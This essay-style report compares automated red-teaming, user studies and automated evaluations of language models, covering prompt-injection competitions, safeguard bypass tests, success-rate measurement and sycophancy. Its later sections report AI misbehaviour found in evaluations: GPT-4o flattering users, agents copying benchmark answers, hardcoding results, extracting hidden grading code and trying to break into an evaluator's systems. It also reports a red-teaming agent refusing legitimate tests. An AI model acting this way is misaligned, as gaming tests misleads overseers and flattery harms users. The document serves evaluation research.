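Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closer to counting failure modes in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for six kinds of failure, including leaking data, misusing tools and deliberately underperforming. Their automated search started from known examples, used a model to write variations, and kept those that exposed a weakness or added variety. It found 47 validated vulnerabilities, while three AI safety experts found 12.

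Both sides had the same query limit, but equal queries don't mean equal time or money. The search was limited to 1,000 attack prompts, and the system could process about 120 a minute, so a full run would take less than ten minutes. An expert who spent two minutes on each of 1,000 prompts would need more than 33 hours. Given equal time, the search could have tried many more prompts, but it might not have found many more vulnerabilities. It found 49 when Wei and colleagues doubled the limit and 52 when they removed it.

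The paper defines its discovery rate as vulnerabilities per unit of time, but its headline figure, a rate 3.9 times higher, is 47 divided by 12, so it doesn't measure speed.

The experts' score of 12 may also be low for people. Attacks filled in from public templates found 18 vulnerabilities with the same number of queries, and those templates record what earlier researchers had discovered, so older human ideas applied mechanically found more than the experts did. With only three experts, one unusually good or bad person could also have changed the total considerably, as Gray and Salzman warned about the usability experiments. An older automated tool found 23, so the choice of tool mattered too.

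The count depends on what qualifies as a vulnerability. In one case, the model invented realistic personal details about people, and Wei and colleagues counted this as a data leak even though the details might not be real. A travel company might treat revealing a customer's passport number and making one up as different failure modes that need different fixes.

### Severity, speed and the size of the crowd

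In November 2026 Anthropic published results for its automated red teamer, Anvil. *Anthropic新AI红客来了* (智东西, 2026) reports that Anvil found a more severe way past biosecurity safeguards than human testers did in 23 of 24 test combinations, and tied in the other. *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (Radar Digital, 2026) adds that the automated tests took no more than 48 hours. In one earlier bounty programme for such safeguards, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe weakness for one of eight test questions and lesser weaknesses for three others.

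Anvil also needed 435 requests to find its first substantial leak of a model's private reasoning, while human experts needed about 102,200. These results are impressive, but they measure the worst failure each side found and the number of requests it took to find the first one. A red team that quickly found one severe weakness and then kept finding the same one would do well on both measures.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), people as a group did better than an automated search. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both sides attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The people came from a competition with more than 500 participants, and the search had one run per scenario. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than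 the search. Nasr and colleagues found that the search's results varied greatly from run to run and thought several independent runs would have helped it significantly.

The results of this comparison depend heavily on pooling. A crowd gets credit for a scenario if any one member succeeds, so its score rises with its size even if nobody becomes more skilled. Pooling several runs of an automated tool raises its score in the same way. The results of a crowd of hundreds are therefore a poor guide to what the travel company will get if it hires two red teamers.

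Crowds have become a regular part of testing. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the prompt-injection competition between late 2025 and August 2026, and mentions a separate three-week bounty for attacks on agents in commercial use. Crowds sometimes use automation too. In HackAPrompt, a competition described in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), participants wrote most prompts by hand, but some teams built tools to test prompts in bulk.

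### What a success rate counts

The two competitions also show how much a success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. In HackAPrompt, participants could experiment in a practice area and then submit their best prompts. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, participants could try an attack several times before asking for a judgement.

| Unit | HackAPrompt | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
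| Attempts | 7.7% succeeded | 3.2% succeeded |
| Attacks submitted for judging | 83.2% succeeded | 12.8% succeeded |
| Goals that at least one person reached | 9 of 10 | 35% to 100%, depending on the model |

The defences in HackAPrompt stopped 92% of attempts but failed on nine goals out of ten. Similarly, only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in the later competition, but at least one succeeded in more than a third of the scenarios. For the travel company, the share of scenarios with a successful attack is the better guide to whether a determined attacker can cancel a stranger's booking. The share of attempts that succeed is more useful for estimating how much work the attacker would have to do.

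Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates are meaningless for this kind of reason. They say a comparison is meaningful only if the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and the test measures those quantities accurately. They liken failing the first condition to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for patients on a new drug and three-year survival for everyone else.

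One study reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreaking method and 31% for an established one. The researchers sampled 392 replies per request for the new method and scored the most promising, but sampled only one reply per request for the established method. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the figures don't show that the new method was better.

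Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well repetition alone works. They sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, and sampled 50 replies to each. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best specialised method in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, with a slightly different judge. Anyone who sells the travel company an automated red-teaming tool should be able to show that it beats repeating plain requests.

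Accurate measurement is difficult because somebody, or some program, has to decide which replies are failures. Suppose two versions of the travel agent each really fail in half of all attacks. With version A, the judge catches 90% of the failures but also flags 30% of the safe replies. With version B, it catches 76% and flags 16%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both versions, yet the measured rates are

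- version A: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 60%
- version B: 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 46%

The company would conclude that version B was safer, although the two versions are equally easy to attack. Chouldechova and colleagues use these measured rates to show that a judge's overall accuracy is not enough. Testers need to check its errors separately for each system and each method of attack, because a judge may misclassify one system's refusals or label the nonsensical replies that one method produces as harmful.

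*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews 76 red-teaming papers and scores identical model outputs in eight ways. It reports that the choice of scoring method and cutoff could change the success rate and, in one comparison, which model appeared more robust. The experiment covered only two models and two attacks, so it doesn't show how often rankings reverse.

Sometimes the goals themselves are poor. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activity from an earlier benchmark. Only one clearly broke the company policy that the benchmark claimed to test, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. If a model answered all ten, the attack success rate would be 100%, even though nine of the requests were borderline or harmless.

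For these reasons, the results in this section shouldn't be ranked by size. GPT-Red's 84% is a share of scenarios with repeated access to one model, and the 69.5% on Crucible is a share of cases in which a user took on a challenge and could keep trying. The travel company can still use a success rate to check a repair if it runs the same attacks on both versions of the agent, with the same number of tries and a judge it has checked on both.

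### Many working attacks, few kinds of failure

Even a sound success rate doesn't measure how varied the attacks are. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, 63 successful attacks were minor variations on one template, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A report could present this as 63 successful attacks, 21 broken scenarios or one weakness in how models follow instructions. The last description would be the most useful to a developer trying to fix the problem.

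The number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. An attack count can keep rising because each new variation counts as another success, unlike the number of different problems found in a usability test, which levels off. The steady growth shows that the models remained vulnerable, but participants may not have kept discovering new weaknesses.

The total number of vulnerabilities an automated search finds can hide a loss of variety. When Wei and colleagues removed the rule that their search had to cover all the categories, it still found 44 vulnerabilities, nearly as many as before, but in two categories instead of six. When they removed the rule against similar prompts, the number of new attack patterns fell from 12 to six. Without explicit instructions to vary its attacks, an automated red team may keep exploiting whatever works.

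In the full version of the search, 12 of the 47 vulnerabilities were new patterns by the researchers' own measure, which compared them with known attacks. This is the best evidence here that automation can do more than rediscover known failures. But the researchers chose the six categories, so the search found new examples of kinds of failure that people had already described.

OpenAI makes a stronger claim, that an early version of GPT-Red found a new class of attack. However, a strategy with the same name had the highest success rate of the 27 that Dziemian and colleagues identified in people's attempts in late 2025. Neither source establishes whether GPT-Red or the human competitors used it first. A new class of attack may also lead to a familiar failure. In the vending machine test, GPT-Red worked out how to get another customer's order cancelled, but it had been given that goal in advance.

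Naming the goals takes knowledge of the business. A former ticket agent might realise that an airline cancels the return flight when a passenger misses the outbound one, and ask whether the booking agent ever tells customers to skip a leg. An automated tool can then try the question in hundreds of forms. Chouldechova and colleagues recognise this use of red teaming, in which one convincing example proves that a problem exists. Their objections to success rates don't apply here because no rate is needed.

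Practitioners often defend human red teaming on similar grounds, though their evidence is weaker than the numerical comparisons. *Organization Matters* (2025) interviewed 15 red teamers, 11 of whom had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them. One said that detecting harmful content often takes human thinking. These interviews predate GPT-Red and Anvil, so they describe distrust of weaker tools. They also showed that human red teams seldom involved ordinary users and risked testing for harms they had only imagined.

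In the May 2026 article *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda, a developer of a red-teaming agent, thought skilled people were still better at long and subtle lines of reasoning, context-dependent deception, and areas with few past attacks to learn from. But nobody had formally compared the agent with experts. Dheekonda also reported that the model behind the agent sometimes refused to plan legitimate tests because it classified them as harmful. These refusals could leave gaps in the most sensitive areas, where a company most needs testing.

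Access to the system may matter as much as who attacks it. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic reports that government red teamers found more sophisticated vulnerabilities when they had deeper access, including to unfinished safeguards and unprotected versions of the model. Fortune's *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (2025) reports that hackers from the DEF CON conference warned that AI vulnerabilities would remain a serious risk without a fundamental overhaul of security practices.

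Ordinary software testing offers a better way to compare two methods. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two automated tools that Google uses to find security flaws in the part of its Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. One is a language-model system and the other is a fuzzer, which generates large numbers of test programs. Over six months, the language-model system found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37, with an overlap of 25%. This way of matching reports tends to underestimate overlap, so Google's researchers also tested whether each tool could have found the other's discoveries, and estimated an overlap of about 60%. By either estimate, a substantial share of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one of the tools, and Groß recommends using both.

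The travel company could run a small version of this comparison. It would give two red teamers and an automated tool the same test account and the same week to find anything that could harm a customer. Someone who did not know the source of each report would then group the reports by cause. If the tool produced 300 working attacks with four causes, and the people produced nine with five causes, the company would first count the causes that appeared on only one list. It should then give the tool the causes that only the people had found, to see whether it could not trigger those failures or had never tested for them.

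## What do studies with real users find that other tests miss?

Red teamers and automated tools write requests meant to expose failures. A customer of the travel company only wants to change a flight, and may leave out a detail the booking agent needs or miss an important line in its reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much such slips can affect results. Three language models did well on a medical task by themselves, but people who used them for the task did no better than people without them, and did worse on one measure.

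### Good answers alone, poor answers with people

Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine falling ill at home. Three doctors had written ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right action for each. Four other doctors had listed the conditions worth considering. Participants read up to two scenarios each, chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

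The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted health website. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using those models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in under 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

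The comparison between models alone and people with models somewhat favours the models. The models alone received the whole scenario in the doctors' words, and an answer counted as correct if any condition it listed was relevant, which rewards long lists. Comparing people with models to the control group is fairer, because both groups were people who had read the same text. The firmer finding is therefore that the models did not help people, although they could produce the right answers.

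A much smaller user test would have exposed the problem. If 10 of 30 people had named a relevant condition, the true rate would probably be between about 20% and 50%, far below 95%. Bean and colleagues needed hundreds of answers per group to compare the models with an ordinary web search, but a developer who only wanted to know whether something was badly wrong could have found out in an afternoon.

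### Where the conversations broke down

The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows at what point the right answer was lost.

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The person's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

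On average, about 26 percentage points of the drop occurred because the model never mentioned a relevant condition to the person. At least another 34 were lost after the model had mentioned one. Command R+ did worst alone and best in conversation, so a company choosing a model from the first row might have picked the wrong one. However, the margins of error in the second row are about six points either way.

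To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out some of the information the model needed, and only seven of those people mentioned further symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. The models made mistakes too. In two conversations, the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the person supplied more details. In one conversation, the model recommended both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number to somebody in Britain.

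People also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

In the most worrying pair of conversations, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario were signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, but only one of the two had said that the headache came on suddenly. The different advice may therefore also reflect that the model did not ask for a missing fact. The researchers note that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms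 are important.

An expert inspector might have predicted some of this. For example, an inspector doing a cognitive walkthrough could have noticed that an empty text box gives patients no hint about which symptoms to mention. The study did not include an expert inspection, so it can't show whether inspectors would have caught the problem or how serious they would have judged it.

### Benchmarks and simulated patients

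Two cheaper tests did not predict the failure. The first was MedQA, a widely used set of questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with its users' results, making 30 comparisons across three models and ten scenarios. The model's exam score was higher than its users' score for naming conditions in all 30 comparisons, and higher than their score for choosing an action in 26. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored under 20%.

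The researchers found little sign that people struggled more in the scenarios with lower exam scores. Such a pattern could have made the benchmark useful even if its scores were too high. However, some scenarios had very few matching questions (six for tinnitus and ten for bleeding around the brain), so chance could have hidden a weak relationship.

The second test replaced the participants with simulated patients. The researchers had GPT-4o play a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and let it consult each of the three models ten times per scenario, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, well above the human results.

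Simulated patients were also a poor guide to which scenarios people found difficult. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real people on average scored only two to three points higher at choosing an action, depending on the model, and the same or slightly lower at naming conditions. With only ten scenarios per model, the margins of error are wide, so there may be some relationship, but a close one is very unlikely.

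The simulated patients varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten of their answers about what action to take were correct or none were. GPT-4o played every patient with the same instructions, while real people forgot different symptoms, asked different questions and drew different conclusions from the same advice. More varied simulated patients might do better, but the study didn't include any.

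Despite this result, other kinds of simulation may still be useful. Williams and colleagues had more success replaying ChatGPT conversations, because real users' messages already contained the omissions and odd phrasings that a simulated patient has to invent. But a replay that stops at the model's next reply can't show what the person would have done with it, and the medical assistants lost most of their correct answers at that step. The travel company could use old customer messages to test how its agent responds, but it would still need to test with real customers to learn whether they understand the response.

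### Three kinds of test on the same applications

NIST ran a pilot comparison of a fixed script, red teaming and field testing as part of ARIA, a programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications.

*NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) describes model testing as the use of a fixed script to check whether an application did what its developers claimed. Field testing would also examine how people perceived the information they received and what they intended to do next.

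NIST used harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones so that it could test with members of the public. An application that discussed a television series without spoiling the plot stood in for one that must withhold private or dangerous information. A meal planner stood in for systems that serve some groups of people worse than others, and a travel planner for systems that confidently state falsehoods. However, people looking for a plot spoiler may try less hard than people looking for a real secret.

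Seven annotators judged 508 dialogues, and the red teamers and field testers also answered questionnaires. NIST combined the results into scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. It used a "measurement tree", which *Branching Out* (2025) describes as a way to combine user feedback, expert annotation and benchmark results. Answers to individual questions form the lowest level, and each higher level summarises the one below, so a reader can trace a high score back to the answers that caused it. NIST published three examples.

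| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |
| TV series guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |

Each application did worst on a different test. If these scores were reliable, a developer who ran only the script would have worried about the meal planner and released the travel planner with few doubts, even though people had noticeably more trouble with the travel planner than you would expect from its script results.

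But the scores are only illustrations. The script had eight prompts for the meal planner, five for the travel planner and three for the TV guide. Schwartz and colleagues had planned a small script because they assumed that developers had already tested their models extensively. The meal planner's prompts also combine awkward demands for a barbecue, including a vegetarian guest, coeliac disease and a request for the food to be as raw as possible. Its score of 6.30 may reflect these eight prompts more than the meals people usually plan. In all three examples, the overall score equals the highest of the three test scores, so the script alone determined the meal planner's overall result.

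NIST warns that comparisons between the applications are not meaningful, because each had a different task. Comparing the three tests of one application also needs care, because the red-teaming and field-testing scores average the annotators' judgements with the testers' own impressions, while the scripted test has no testers and uses only the annotators' judgements. On the annotators' judgements alone, the travel planner scores 0.72 in the scripted test, 3.52 in red teaming and 3.06 in field testing. The two tests with people still score well above the script, and their scores are similar to each other.

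The TV guide shows what field testers can add. It scored 0 on whether it had revealed spoilers, but 5.00, the middle of the scale, on each of the questions about whether its information was unhelpful, incomplete or unsatisfying. An application can avoid spoilers by telling people very little, and a test that checked only for spoilers would have passed this one. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* quotes NIST's Mark Przybocki similarly arguing that human testers can reveal effects nobody knew about in advance. However, the pilot's published scores don't list the failure modes that only field testers found, so a company can't use them to estimate how many it would miss without field testing.

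The pilot report described one exercise that NIST ran on submitted applications. In September 2026, NIST followed the pilot with a planning manual that sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation.

### A danger that users did not confirm

User studies can also expose false alarms. AI developers and governments worry that language models could help untrained people do dangerous work in biology, partly because the models have begun to outperform experts on biology benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory with 153 people who had little or no experience of such work.

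The researchers gave all participants internet access and gave a randomly chosen half access to the leading models of mid-2025 as well, without the usual safety filters. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main measure was the share of participants who completed a core sequence of laboratory tasks. Before the trial, the researchers had assumed that the models would more than double this share, as had a panel of subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events).

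| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Panel's forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people succeeded without the models and four with them, but these numbers are too small to show that the models were useless. A trial like this would have detected a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. People with models also got further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with models than without. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large effect, but it is consistent with a modest one.

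*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a very different result for tasks done on a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a range from 2.63 to 6.87. Experts with only the internet also attempted four of the task sets, and the novices with models beat them on three. Both studies involved real people, so adding users to a test is not enough to make it realistic. Answering a difficult question requires knowledge that a model can supply, while laboratory work also depends on manual skill and on recognising when something looks wrong. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

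The two biology studies do agree with the medical one that people can struggle to get good answers from a capable model. Zhang found that models working alone often beat novices who used them. In the laboratory, people who used the models more did not do better, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Benchmarks miss this difficulty because their questions are already well formed, usually by experts.

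The predicted jump in success looks like a false alarm for the novices and models in the trial, since the researchers could not confirm it. They caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Newer models may help more, and people may get better at using them. A developer may also reasonably keep a safeguard against such a serious danger after one small trial fails to find the expected effect, whereas the travel company could drop a complaint about an unclear button after watching 20 customers use it without trouble.

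### What user studies miss

In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run studies of "uplift", which is how much access to AI improves people's performance. The experts' 16 studies ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A study with 110 people is large for usability testing but too small to catch rare failures reliably.

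Most of these studies recruited whoever was easy to reach, through partner organisations, social media or direct contact. Bean and colleagues instead matched their participants to the British population, but those participants were acting out an illness from a written description. Real patients have no such description and may be frightened or in pain, which could make them more or less careful. We can't tell which from this study. In the laboratory trial, 81% of participants were undergraduates, who may differ in both skill and determination from the people governments worry about.

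Many user studies are also too short to catch failures that develop over time. The medical study covered at most two scenarios per person. ARIA required each application to start every session from the same state, so testers never used an assistant that had built up wrong assumptions about them over several weeks. A one-day study would also have missed how opinions changed in the laboratory trial. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think the models had helped them less, while those without models became more convinced that a model would have helped.

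In longer studies, the models change while the study is running. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the last three weeks of the laboratory trial, and the researchers made them available to participants. Freezing the version avoids this, but then the results apply to a model that people may soon stop using. Publication adds more delay. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* appeared on 9 February 2026, almost 16 months after the last conversation it analysed. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but they consider it unclear whether patients will benefit or whether the gap between benchmark scores and benefit to patients will only widen.

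One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people often confuse how well users can apply AI to a task now with how well they will apply it a few years after a model's release. A trial can measure only current performance, but safety decisions usually depend on later performance. Standards for such studies are still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on draft guidance until 22 February 2027.

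Users may also fail to notice that a system has harmed them. In the medical study, people who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes, although they were worse at identifying relevant conditions. ARIA's field testers gave the meal planner a risk score of 2.03, while annotators who read the same kind of dialogue gave it 3.56. The testers and annotators answered different questions, so the gap is only suggestive. User satisfaction can mislead developers even in much larger tests. An update to GPT-4o did well in OpenAI's A/B tests (live comparisons of two versions) but turned out to flatter people excessively.

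Bean and colleagues could detect the harm because they compared people's answers with the doctors' lists instead of asking whether the model had been helpful. In a user study, the travel company similarly has to compare each booking record with what the customer asked for. Otherwise it could miss the agent's mistaken cancellation of a whole hotel stay, because the customer may give the agent full marks and find out only at check-in.

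## What do automated evaluations miss that experts notice?

Comparing every booking record with the customer's request by hand takes a long time, so developers automate it. An automated evaluation consists of a set of inputs, a grader and a score. The travel company might write 200 requests, run the agent on a copy of its booking system, have a program compare the resulting bookings with the right ones, and report the percentage that match. Each part can hide a failure. The inputs may leave out the request that triggers it. The grader may check only the final bookings, and so pass an agent that charged the wrong card. The score counts all failed tasks equally, so declining a task lowers it as much as cancelling the wrong flight.

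Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that the result also depends on the scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control software around the model. In one benchmark, the task instructions required a blank answer if an agent could not find the information, but the scaffold's instructions required an answer marked as unsuccessful. Some models explained why they had no answer, and the grader treated the explanation as a wrong answer.

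### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked updates to ChatGPT at the time. It ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. Experienced model designers also talked to the new version in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations mostly tested for harm that a malicious user could do. Finally, OpenAI ran a small A/B test, in which it gave some users the new version and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it.

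In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the evaluation and A/B test results and decided to launch the update.

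The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had shown that something was wrong. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports from those days. In one, a user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied that it was proud of them.

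A larger A/B test would probably not have caught this. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and to judge it, so a model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would score higher in the test for doing so. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and warns that models learn to score well on a proxy in ways nobody intended. More users would have made the ratings more precise, but the ratings would still have measured how much people liked the answers.

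It might have helped OpenAI more to have outsiders rate a few hundred conversations from the A/B test. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, reports AI researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably results when the person who writes a prompt also rates the reply. Someone reading another person's conversation has less reason to enjoy the flattery in it. However, I don't know of any evidence on how well this would have worked for GPT-4o.

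### How far to trust a tester's unease

Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release, and the testers sensed something that the other signals didn't show. OpenAI concluded that it should have paid closer attention to the testers. Lambert goes further, quoting Jeff Bezos's rule that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right.

But the testers didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. Nobody had asked them to look for it, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Their report that the model felt slightly off gave OpenAI's managers little to act on, because they couldn't tell from it whether the fault was serious or what to repair. Such a report would also have won nothing at the DEF CON contest, where judges wanted evidence of a systematic flaw.

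A checklist might have led OpenAI to test for sycophancy before launch. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so an inspector who tried to make the model break each rule would have had to test for it. Similarly, in the CheckList experiment, people with a list of abilities to test found more than twice as many bugs as people without one. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but none of this work had become part of its pre-launch checks.

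Nobody has reported how often testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine. Lambert writes that models that feel odd are common and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them. For instance, many programmers thought Claude 3.7 was worse than its predecessor, but Lambert considers its behavioural problems minor.

Suppose a developer prepares 20 updates, two of which have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about both of those and six sound ones. Their thoroughness is perfect because they caught both faults, but their validity is 25% because only two of their eight warnings were right. Blocking every update that made testers uneasy would stop both faulty ones and delay six sound ones. We don't know whether real testers do better or worse. OpenAI had released only five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in about a year, so even a complete record of its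 testers' hunches would have given a very rough estimate.

A hunch is more useful as a reason to run another test. If an inspector finds the travel agent "a bit pushy", the company can take 100 requests that a cheap fare would satisfy and count how often the old and new versions recommend a more expensive one. OpenAI could have described the same bad plans to both versions of GPT-4o and counted how often each approved. Such a test is easy to design once someone has identified what seems wrong, which the testers had not yet done.

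### Did OpenAI's changes work?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its checks and to give hands-on testing more weight. It said problems with deception, reliability or personality could block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early.

The evidence that these changes worked is thin. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted in a brief that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently. Georgetown Law found some evidence that sycophancy persisted, but that evidence covered the whole industry and did not compare OpenAI's releases before and after the changes. It also warned that models might become sycophantic in subtler ways. Users complained about the April version within days because its flattery was so obvious. A lack of complaints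 about later versions would therefore not show that OpenAI had solved the problem.

Results from the same sycophancy evaluation, run on every release since April 2025, would be better evidence. To judge OpenAI's decision to give hands-on testing more weight, we would also need to know which launches testers objected to, how OpenAI responded, and whether further tests confirmed the testers' concerns.

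### Reading the transcripts behind a score

Experts can also examine an automated evaluation afterwards by reading the transcripts. A transcript records the agent's instructions, its actions and the responses it received, often with its written reasoning. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, with 21,730 runs in total. For three of the benchmarks, they used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts for problems such as shortcuts, violated instructions and faulty tools, then checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand.

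In eight cases, an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. Other agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. The transcripts also showed that some low scores were misleading. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Some of those agents might have failed anyway, so such obstacles caused at most about 40% of the failures.

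Kapoor and colleagues also ran an airline benchmark that closely resembles the travel company's problem. One of its official scaffolds included real test questions among the worked examples it gave the agent. They discovered this only after paying for the runs and had to discard the results. Elsewhere, they found an agent that booked flights with the wrong credit card, which a customer would mind far more than a refusal.

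The hand check shows how many of the flagged transcripts were false alarms, but not how many problems the search missed. Someone would also have to read transcripts that the search did not flag to find that out.

Kirgis and colleagues collected similar cases from several evaluators. The errors went in both directions.

| What the evaluation measured | What closer inspection found |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a set of software tasks | A scoring bug made the result 16% too low |
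| Claude Opus 4.5 on reproducing published research | The grader accepted too narrow a range of answers, which made the result 17% too low |
| Agents' success in all of five attempts at airline tasks | Errors and ambiguities in the tasks understated it by nearly 50% |
| Software repairs that passed a benchmark's tests | The people who maintain the software would have rejected half of them |

The last row comes closest to showing what an expert adds to an automated grader. The repairs worked well enough to pass, but a maintainer also cares whether other people can read the code and build on it. The first three rows matter to a buyer for the opposite reason, since a faulty test could lead the travel company to reject a sound agent.

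Reading transcripts can completely change a result. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

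| How METR treated attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considered none of these estimates robust. A grader that checked only the final answers would have produced roughly the last figure, about 24 times the first, without indicating a problem.

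Other evaluators have found the same behaviour. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to search transcripts of its cybersecurity tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat. One task was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. One model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert.

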